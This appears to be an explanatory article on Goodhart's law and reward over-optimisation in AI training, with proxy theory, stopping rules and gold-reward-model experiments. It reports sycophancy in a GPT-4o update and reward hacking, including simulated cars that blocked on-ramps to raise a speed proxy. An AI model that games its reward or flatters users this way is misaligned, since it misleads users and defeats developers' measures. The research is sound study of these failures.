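# Early Signs of Goodhart Failure in AI Training and Public Performance Measurement

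## Proxies, over-optimisation and what a warning sign must do

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and researchers now apply it to schools, hospitals, policing and the training of AI systems. All of these rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a true outcome that is hard to measure. For example, a waiting-time figure stands in for prompt care, and a rating model's score stands in for helpfulness. Under enough pressure, the proxy can keep improving while the true outcome stalls or gets worse. Because the proxy looks healthy throughout, detecting the failure early requires another measurement to serve as a warning sign.

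In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The update did well in the company's automated tests, and users in small trials liked it. But it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the trial users' positive reactions.

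In the Phoenix hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), official data showed that a sample of 226 new patients waited an average of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) found that their average wait was 115 days. Local leaders' performance appraisals, which counted towards awards and pay rises, used the understated waits.

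### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have disturbed any of them, but in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led Goodhart to remark, at a conference in Sydney, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line". Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities were real but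 depended on the institutions of the period in which economists had collected the data.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a harsher claim in the same years, arguably earlier. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. One of his examples was the police "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. Where police forces were under pressure to raise it, burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed. This practice corrupted both the clearance rate and the justice process.

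The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another, even if nobody cheats.

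These versions make different predictions. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without harming the goal. Strathern's drops the second quantity and implies an abrupt change from a good measure to a bad one. Campbell's is the only one in which the underlying work gets worse. Because that damage grows as the measure is used more, it should be detectable while it is still small, which makes Campbell's version the most useful of the three for finding early signs.

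### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

None of the three wordings specifies a mechanism. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. These often occur together, but the paper's simple models of them imply different traces in data.

Noise in a measure is enough to cause the regressional variant. Suppose a firm hires the top scorers on a test that reflects skill and luck equally. Someone who scores 20 points above the average can be expected to be only 10 points above it in skill. If the firm tests its hires again, their scores will fall back towards the average by a predictable fraction. The hires are still better than average, and a stricter cut-off still selects better people. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure, so this kind of shortfall is a poor reason for alarm.

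In the extremal variant, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low above the speeds they were designed for, so that storms with similar readings do very different amounts of damage. The failure appears as a bend or break in the relationship at high values of the proxy, which no amount of data from the ordinary range will show. An analyst needs observations from the extreme range or, failing that, a measure of how far the system has moved from the ordinary range.

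Causal failures occur when the intervention itself changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A planner who builds windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind may build so many that they slow the wind and invalidate the model. The relationship can change at ordinary values of the proxy as well as extreme ones, and the change starts with the intervention. The natural check is therefore to compare the relationship before and after the intervention, or between places with and without it.

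The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. The standard example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Traces of this variant should concentrate where someone stands to gain and in whatever is easiest to alter. They may show up as an odd cluster of results that just meet a target, a pattern analysts have looked for in hospital waiting times. They may also be absent from the data used to design the measure. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this situation, with a prediction formula fitted to honest data and people who later manipulate the inputs at a known cost.

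### Optimisation pressure in AI training

In AI, the pressure on a proxy comes largely from reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model, called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No formula exists for a good chatbot reply, so developers usually collect human judgements of which of two replies is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model gives each reply a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

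Developers also track how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P(x)$ the probability that the trained policy gives to an output and $Q(x)$ the probability under the starting policy, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For example, a prompt might have two possible replies, each of which the starting policy gives half the time. If training leaves those probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0. If it shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Real models have too many possible replies to sum over, so developers sample replies from the trained policy and average the difference between each reply's log-probability under the trained policy and under the starting policy. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of this figure from the reward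 to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

The same figure is a rough gauge of extremal risk. A reward model learns from a limited range of replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation drives a policy towards outputs that were rare in that range, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score. But a large divergence shows only that the policy has changed a lot, not whether it has improved.

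Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true outcome starts to fall. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimised model has improved at the proxy, even on new examples, and that the fault lies in the proxy. Testing on fresh prompts, the usual defence against overfitting, therefore does not help, because scores from the same reward model will rise on those prompts too. Detecting the problem directly requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of the true outcome that nobody trains on or rewards.

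### Gap, stall and collapse

Writers on Goodhart's law often don't distinguish between three events: the gap between the proxy and the true outcome widens, the true outcome stops improving, and the true outcome falls. The invented figures below, with both quantities on the same 100-point scale, show how far apart in time these events can be.

| Checkpoint | Proxy | True outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
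| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 3 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| 4 | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| 5 | 90 | 55 | 35 |

The gap between the proxy and the true outcome opens at checkpoint 2, while training is still improving both. Stopping there would give up 4 points of real improvement. Between checkpoints 3 and 4 the true outcome stalls, and further effort is wasted but harmless. The true outcome falls only after checkpoint 4, the turning point, while the proxy still rises. "Collapse" should refer to that fall, although Goodhart used the word for the breakdown of a statistical relationship.

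Theorists draw similar distinctions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the proxy stops being informative but performance on the goal keeps improving. The term "reward hacking" is used more loosely. Wang and colleagues apply it where optimisation degrades the true reward, but it also commonly covers any high reward earned through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task.

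The gap between a reward model's score and the true outcome is hard to measure because the score has no natural unit. A two-point rise in the score cannot be compared with a two-point rise in user satisfaction until both are on a common scale, and the choice of scale can make a gap appear or vanish. Telling whether the true outcome is improving or worsening does not require a common scale, provided that someone measures that outcome.

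Of the two opening cases, Phoenix shows a large gap at a single time, between a reported wait of 24 days and a real wait of 115. The comparison does not establish that real waits were getting longer as reported ones improved. OpenAI judged that the outcome did get worse with GPT-4o, but it based this on early use of the released model. Its pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

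### How to judge a warning sign

A warning sign sorts cases, such as training runs, schools or hospitals, into those that set off an alarm and those that do not. Its recall is the share of failing cases that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that do. Its precision is the share of alarms that come from failing cases. Precision matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an alarm they have just received.

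Many studies of detectors report the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how common failure is. For the same reason, users cannot tell from it what share of alarms will be right.

Lead time is the interval between an alarm and a failure event, so it means little until the event is defined. In the table above, an alarm at checkpoint 3 comes one checkpoint before the turning point and two before the first measured fall. A more sensitive threshold will usually lengthen the lead time but add false alarms, so the two have to be judged together. An average lead time can also make a detector look better than it is if it leaves out the failures the detector missed. A warning also has to reach someone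 who will act on it. Between 2005 and the Phoenix findings nine years later, the VA Office of Inspector General had published 18 reports on scheduling failures and long waits. OpenAI's testers gave their warning before launch, and the company overruled it. Whether that was unreasonable at the time depends on how often similar misgivings had proved unfounded, and OpenAI gives no figures on that.

The people who use a sign must also be able to compute it. Some signs require only the training logs, while others require the model's internal activity, a second test or a trusted human judgement. The 115-day figure came from auditors reviewing a sample of individual appointments, which is far too slow for daily monitoring. Someone independent of the authority that set the target should also be able to compute the sign. Goodhart notes that such authorities often want to show that the target has been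 met, and may hold back when they notice manipulation.

Precision depends on how rare failure is. Suppose 5% of training runs fail, and a detector catches 80% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Correct alarms then occur in 4% of all runs (0.05 × 0.80) and false alarms in 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), so about 46% of alarms are right. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to roughly 0.5%.

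The same detector looks far better in an experiment where half the runs fail, because 94% of its alarms there are right. Researchers often build such experiments because rare failures are expensive to study, but the precision figures from these experiments do not carry over to ordinary training. In ordinary training, where 5% of runs fail, an alarm raises the probability of failure about ninefold, to 46%. That is ample reason to have someone read a sample of outputs, but perhaps not enough to abandon an expensive run.

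The false-alarm rate must also be measured over complete sound runs, not isolated checkpoints. A rate of 5% per run is tolerable, but a detector with a 5% rate at each of 20 checkpoints would raise at least one false alarm in 64% of sound runs if errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are usually correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

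## What theory says about when a proxy turns harmful

### Error that is only noise

The simplest model of a proxy adds random error to the true value. Write $V$ for the true value, $X$ for the error and $U = V + X$ for the proxy score. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances $a$ and $b$. If the score is $u$, a true value of $v$ requires an error of $u - v$, so the probability of $v$ is proportional to

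$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2b}\right).$$

This is a bell curve in $v$. Its mean lies at its peak, where $v/a = (u-v)/b$, and solving for $v$ gives

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{a}{a+b}\,u.$$

With equal variances, as in the earlier hiring test example, a proxy score of 2 implies an expected true value of 1, and a score of 4 implies 2. The gap between the score and the expected true value doubles, but the expected true value also doubles. Changing the variances changes the slope of this line but keeps it straight, so the model has no point at which the expected true value starts to fall as the score rises, however wide the gap becomes.

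The correlation among top scorers can mislead in the same way. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, in this model, the correlation between proxy and true value among cases above a threshold falls towards 0 as the threshold rises. The remaining cases have nearly identical scores, so their differences in true value come mostly from noise. The case is benign because their expected true value still rises without limit. The result also holds if the error correlates with the true value, provided that the two are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error. An analyst who watched only the top performers would raise a false alarm, which is one reason to check instead whether the correlation weakens across the whole population after rewards begin.

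### Error with heavy tails

An invented example shows how selection can backfire. The true quality of a large pool of candidates is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test measures it exactly, except that a glitch gives one candidate in 1,000 a random bonus of between 100 and a million points. Taking the top half of scorers raises average quality from 5 to 7.5, and taking the top tenth raises it to about 9.5. But the top thousandth consists entirely of candidates who received the bonus, and their average quality is 5. Stricter selection beyond that point favors larger bonuses without raising average quality.

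A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy's error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score most likely reflects a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error and the true value are also independent, the expected true value of cases above a threshold eventually returns to the population average as the threshold rises. The "catastrophe" is the loss of the gains from milder selection, and it leaves the expected outcome no worse than with no selection at all.

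El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the true value has a fixed maximum and the error has a power-law tail, selecting a fraction smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are not general. In an example where the true value also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error, the harm began only at around the top one in four million.

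Majka and El-Mhamdi sort such results by what happens to the true value as the threshold rises:

| Case | Expected true value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | True value has a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the correlation among top scorers vanishes | Both normal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | True value has a fixed maximum, error is exponential |
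| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the true value is low |

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify Goodhart failure from independent heavy-tailed error as weak, because the true value ends at its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the same pattern strong, because further selection does harm after the peak. The second usage is more helpful for detecting a turning point.

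Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence as a safeguard, so a low value is reassuring only if the reward has light tails. Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Training could shift $10/t$ of the probability onto outputs with rewards above $t$, which would raise the average reward by about 15. The KL divergence would be about 0.15 with $t$ at 1,000, and only about 0.0003 with $t$ at a million. If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a divergence of at least 112.

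Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored thousands of random or model-written texts and, for one of the models, also searched for texts with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and sampling can miss very rare errors.

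In theory, a proxy has no turning point if its errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Yet researchers have found one in experiments on language models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depend on the true value. In their example, the true value is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 for the mediocre outputs in between. The expected true value is about 0.88 at a proxy score of 2, but only 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4, because a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large positive error. A proxy can therefore turn harmful even when, as here, no tail is heavy and the proxy is unbiased at every true value.

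### Systems that are already well tuned

Such dependence can come from trade-offs. In the blog post *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth notes that plain noise does no harm, then uses the old story of Soviet managers who judged nail factories by the number of nails and got heaps of tiny, useless ones. The nails' value depends on their number, size and strength. Buying more machines affects only the number, so the nail count is a sound guide to that decision. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so the count can mislead when choosing it.

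Raising the nail count need not do harm at first. If a factory chose its mould at random, it might be making giant, useless nails, and a smaller mould would produce more nails of a more useful size. Wentworth argues that real organisations have usually made such easy gains already, because nobody objects to a change that improves one performance indicator and harms none. They have therefore reached a Pareto optimum, where no indicator, such as the nail count, can improve without another getting worse.

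Trading some quality for quantity can help at first, as it would in a perfectionist factory that makes too few nails. The turning point comes at the best compromise between the two, and continuing past it does harm. The argument implies that a system already tuned on its visible measures has less slack, and so less room for safe optimisation, than a crude one. It also suggests watching for the moment when gains in the proxy start to coincide with losses in other indicators. That moment should come before the turning point, but it cannot show how far away the turning point is, and it will not be visible if nobody measures what is being sacrificed. Wentworth offers no data on how often real systems are at such an optimum.

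### The geometry of achievable behaviour

An example in the comments on Wentworth's post illustrates the trade-off geometrically. The goal is to maximize $x + y$ subject to $x^2 + y^2 \le 2$, but only $x$ can be measured, so it serves as the proxy. At the starting point, $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the true value is 1. The fastest way to raise $x$ is to hold $y$ fixed until $x = 1$, where the true value reaches its maximum of 2. That point is on the edge of the allowed circle, so $x$ can rise further only if $y$ falls. The proxy reaches its maximum at $x \approx 1.41$, $y = 0$, where the true value has fallen to about 1.41.

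In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) show that a similar picture applies to any reinforcement-learning problem with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. Every reward function therefore corresponds to a fixed direction through the solid, and the angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies identically.

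Training that increases the proxy as steeply as possible starts by moving in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards rise at first. When the path hits a face of the solid, it bends to run along that face, and the new direction may raise or lower the true reward. The path bends again at each new face it meets, and each bend reduces the proxy gained per unit of distance. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely late in training. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

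Karwowski and colleagues measure the fall by rescaling the true reward so that the worst achievable policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracting the final true reward from the highest value reached along the way. In the circle example, this "normalised drop height" is about 0.15. They ran their experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions. In each world, they blended the true reward with another random reward to create proxies at increasing distances from it. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real training runs. The experiments do show that a turning point can occur without an adversary or an unusual error distribution.

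The same geometry yields a rule for stopping. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle by which the true reward could differ from the proxy. If a training step points at an angle $\varphi$ away from the proxy, the least favourable true reward lies at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the step, and it falls once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when

$$\frac{\text{gain in expected proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in the solid}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy's direction}.$$

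For an angle of 30 degrees, this means stopping when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum. In the circle example, the two directions are 45 degrees apart, and the rule stops optimization exactly at the best point.

In the experiments, stopping early prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Reward is lost because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle $\theta$ would fall, even if most of them, possibly including the real one, would keep rising. The developer also has to supply $\theta$ in advance. Training stops sooner than necessary if the value is too large, and the guarantee fails if it is too small, in which case the result can be as bad as with no rule.

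The angle between a proxy and the true goal is hardest to bound for behaviour that nobody has yet seen, which is where it matters most. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars are supposed to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a good proxy under normal human driving, but the cars trained to optimise it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. Data on human drivers would have given little hint that average speed and journey time could diverge so much.

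### Why almost every proxy can fail somewhere

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, increasing the proxy can never lower the true reward, so no stopping rule is needed.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true measure. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90%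 of the time earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true measure, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to it. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy. The exception is a finite list of distinct policies, for which a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

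The theorem is of little use as a warning sign because it would apply to nearly every proxy. It shows that a harmful change is possible, but not that training will find one, and it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which no training process would aim to produce. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". In about four-fifths of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues ran, the true reward never fell, although almost all of the proxies were hackable by this standard.

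Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent can be expected to cause harm. The agent pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, in a world where random behaviour is harmless but competent pursuit of an arbitrary objective is disastrous. Avoiding catastrophe would then take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An agent with suitably limited capability still produces valuable results, so their model also has a turning point, this time as capability increases. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that competent pursuit of an arbitrary objective is disastrous, which they motivate with examples but do not test.

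### Working without the true reward

Proxy scores alone cannot locate the turning point, because the same training run may be improving under one possible true reward and getting worse under another. But Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward before training, $r$, can be enough for a limited guarantee. Measuring gains in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards, they prove that

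$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, an alternative to the KL divergence. The bound applies only if the starting policy had some chance of doing everything the trained policy does. As long as the right-hand side is positive, the true outcome must have improved.

The bound is easy to compute for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The figures below assume normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8. The last column gives the real gain if the true value is jointly normal with the proxy, which is the harmless case described at the start of this section.

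| Replies drawn | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain in the harmless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 2.07 | None (−0.34) | 1.66 |

The guarantee ends at just over 20 replies, but in the harmless case the true outcome is still improving at 32. A warning based on the bound would therefore often come too early. Losing the guarantee is a reason to start measuring the true outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome has fallen.

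How large a shift in behaviour appears also depends on the choice of distance. In the heavy-tailed example above, the shift that raised the reward by 15 has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The related Rényi divergence can also penalise such shifts heavily, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting it prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. But in that example only one output in 100,000 comes from the inflated tail, so a divergence estimate based on a few thousand samples would probably miss that tail.

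A practitioner who has some true scores can search for the turning point directly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use outputs with both proxy and true scores to choose how many replies to draw. They argue that under best-of-$n$ the true reward changes direction at most once, which would make the best setting easy to find. That may not always hold. In numerical work with a skewed, log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a true value that rose, fell and then rose past its first peak. The outputs given true scores should include some with very high proxy scores, since the errors that cause a turning point can be almost invisible among typical outputs.

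## Experiments that compare the proxy with a known better score

To locate a turning point in a language model, researchers need a better measure than the proxy at many levels of optimisation pressure. Collecting enough human ratings to produce a smooth curve is prohibitively expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model, which can score as many replies as an experiment needs.

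### The gold-score design

This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The optimisation used only the proxy's score, so the gold score served as a held-out measure. Each proxy learned from a limited set of the gold model's preferences, just as an ordinary reward model learns from a limited set of human preferences.

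Under both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

### The fitted curves and their turning points

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score. These two curves then fitted their results:

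$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. If $\alpha$ is lower than the proxy's own slope, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to regressional error. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal error. If $\beta$ were zero, the gold score would never start to fall, as in the harmless case where the error is normally distributed and independent.

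The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

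With invented best-of-$n$ coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, where it is 1 standard deviation above its starting level. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which reaches 4 at about 147 replies. By a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million replies, the gold score has fallen back to its starting level.

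Those reply counts are approximate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, not its exact value. If a policy has only two equally likely replies, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many samples someone draws. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same reply twice, which is usually true of long replies but not of one-word answers.

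### Forecasting the peak from early data

In the example, the $\beta$ term reduces the linear gain by only 5% at a tenth of the distance to the peak, and by 25% at half the distance. A slightly lower $\alpha$ can have much of the same effect. The two invented best-of-$n$ curves below differ by at most 0.025 up to a KL divergence of 1, but one peaks at a divergence of 4 and the other at about 13.

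| KL divergence | Replies drawn (approx.) | Gold score if α = 1, β = 0.25 | Gold score if α = 0.9, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 13 | 1.2 million | 0.36 | 1.62 |

Someone with data only from the first two rows could not tell whether to stop at 147 replies or at 1.2 million. If the gold scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 6,400 scores for the difference between the two curves at a divergence of 1 to reach two standard errors. Even that estimate assumes these two curves are the only candidates.

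Gao and colleagues did make one successful forecast. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 replies (a KL divergence of about 6), and the curve predicted the new scores well when they extended the experiment to 60,000 replies (a divergence of about 10). But data up to a divergence of 6 can already include the peak, as they would for the first curve in the table, and extending a curve past a visible peak is much easier than predicting the peak beforehand.

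Other training runs may be a better guide to a run's peak than its own early data. Both best-of-$n$ coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer who has pushed several small proxies past their peaks can estimate where a larger one will peak. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, which leaves only $\beta$ to predict. But the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small error in $\beta$ can move the estimate a lot. With $\alpha=0.5$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.14 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 106 to about 171. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails for the earliest data.

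### Why a KL limit does not carry over

Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the previous step's policy, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

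A reinforcement-learning run that follows the curve with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.15$ would reach its highest gold score, 1.55, at a divergence of 106. The limit of 4 that suits the best-of-$n$ example would stop this run at a gold score of 0.79, about half the available gain. A limit of 106 would not protect the best-of-$n$ example, which loses all its gain by a divergence of 16. The proxy score is a fairer basis for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods gave similar curves, although reinforcement learning peaked higher.

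Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the penalty did not improve the gold score, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

A suitable limit also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain that any policy can achieve using $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$. The bound grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of $K$ and $\log M$. Further optimisation past a divergence of about $\log M$ can therefore add little gain and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only $\log 2$, about 0.69.

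The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth in the peak score than for the exact formula.

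Policy size may also affect when the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it gives a verdict. The gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and that of the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. The two results do not directly conflict, because the second is measured in training steps rather than KL divergence. But a step limit tuned on a small policy could stop the training of a large one far too late.

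A very small reported divergence does not guarantee safety either. In a legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That sample is small, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points by the end of training. The units need checking before such divergence figures are compared, because some training software reports the divergence per token, and 0.007 per token adds up to about 2 over a 300-token reply.

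### Over-optimisation under newer training methods

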